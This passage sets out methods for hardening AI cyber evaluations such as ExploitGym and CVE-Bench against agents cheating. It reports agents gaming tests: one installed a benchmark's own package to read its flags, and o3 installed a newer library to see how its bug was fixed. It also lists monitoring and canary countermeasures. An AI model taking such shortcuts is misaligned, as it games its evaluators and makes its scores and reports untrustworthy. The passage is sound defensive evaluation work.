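The first step is to restrict the network. ExploitGym sends all of the agent's outside traffic through a proxy that allows only the standard package repositories for Ubuntu and Python and the tools needed to build V8. CAISI has adopted a similar policy for cyber tests, because installing packages was the most common use of the internet in its transcripts. It also allows a list of approved sites, since agents sometimes had good reasons to consult documentation or a database of factored numbers. CAISI's coding tests now run without any internet access.

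Even package repositories can leak solutions. One agent in *CTFusion* installed the benchmark's own package and found the flags inside. On ordinary programming tasks, CAISI saw o3 install the latest version of a library to read how its developers had fixed the bug. An agent on ExploitGym might obtain the withheld patch the same way, by installing a newer version of the target program. Evaluators can avoid this by installing the likely tools in advance or by providing a private copy of the repository without the target software.

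The next step is to remove solution files from everything the agent can reach. These include reference exploits, write-ups, grading scripts, configuration files that contain flags, and any Git commits made after the vulnerable version. Searching for them works best inside the finished environment, using the agent's own account, because a file that looks private on the evaluator's computer may be readable there.

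Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest planting hidden random values in places that an honest agent has no reason to read. If one of these values turns up in a transcript, the agent has read something it should not have, and its score is unreliable. This applies the idea of a canary string to the test itself instead of to training data. They also propose giving another agent a fixed budget, such as $10,000, and telling it to cheat. If that agent fails, the evaluator has ruled out the cheaper ways to cheat, though the environment may still be insecure.

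The flag should be different in every run, including repeated attempts by the same model, and the scorer's copy should be out of the agent's reach. The prompt should state the rules the evaluators intend to enforce. CAISI's old CVE-Bench prompt restricted agents to the files they had been given, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code. Under the new prompt, agents may download the source code but may not look up exploits or detailed analyses of the vulnerability, and causing the required effect by another route counts as a failure. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms when CAISI reviewed the transcripts.

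During the run, the evaluator should record commands, network traffic and file access from outside the agent's environment, so that the agent can't alter the record. Afterwards, at least two AI judges from different developers should review every attempt that captured a flag. People should settle disagreements and check a random sample of the cases on which the judges agreed. Reviewers need the intended solution wherever one exists. CAISI found it useful to begin with reviewers that marked too much as suspicious, such as every internet search, and then narrow the criteria as people checked the results. If a reviewer confirms that an agent broke a rule to get the flag, the attempt should count as a failure.

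The published results should list captured flags and verified successes separately, along with the number of tasks, the time limit, the network rules and who judged the attempts. They should also break down failures by cause. For example, GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, and those refusals provide little evidence about its skill. A useful summary for GPT-5.5 would state that it attempted each of 898 tasks once with a two-hour limit, captured 210 flags, achieved 120 verified successes, and ran out of time on about 36% of attempts.
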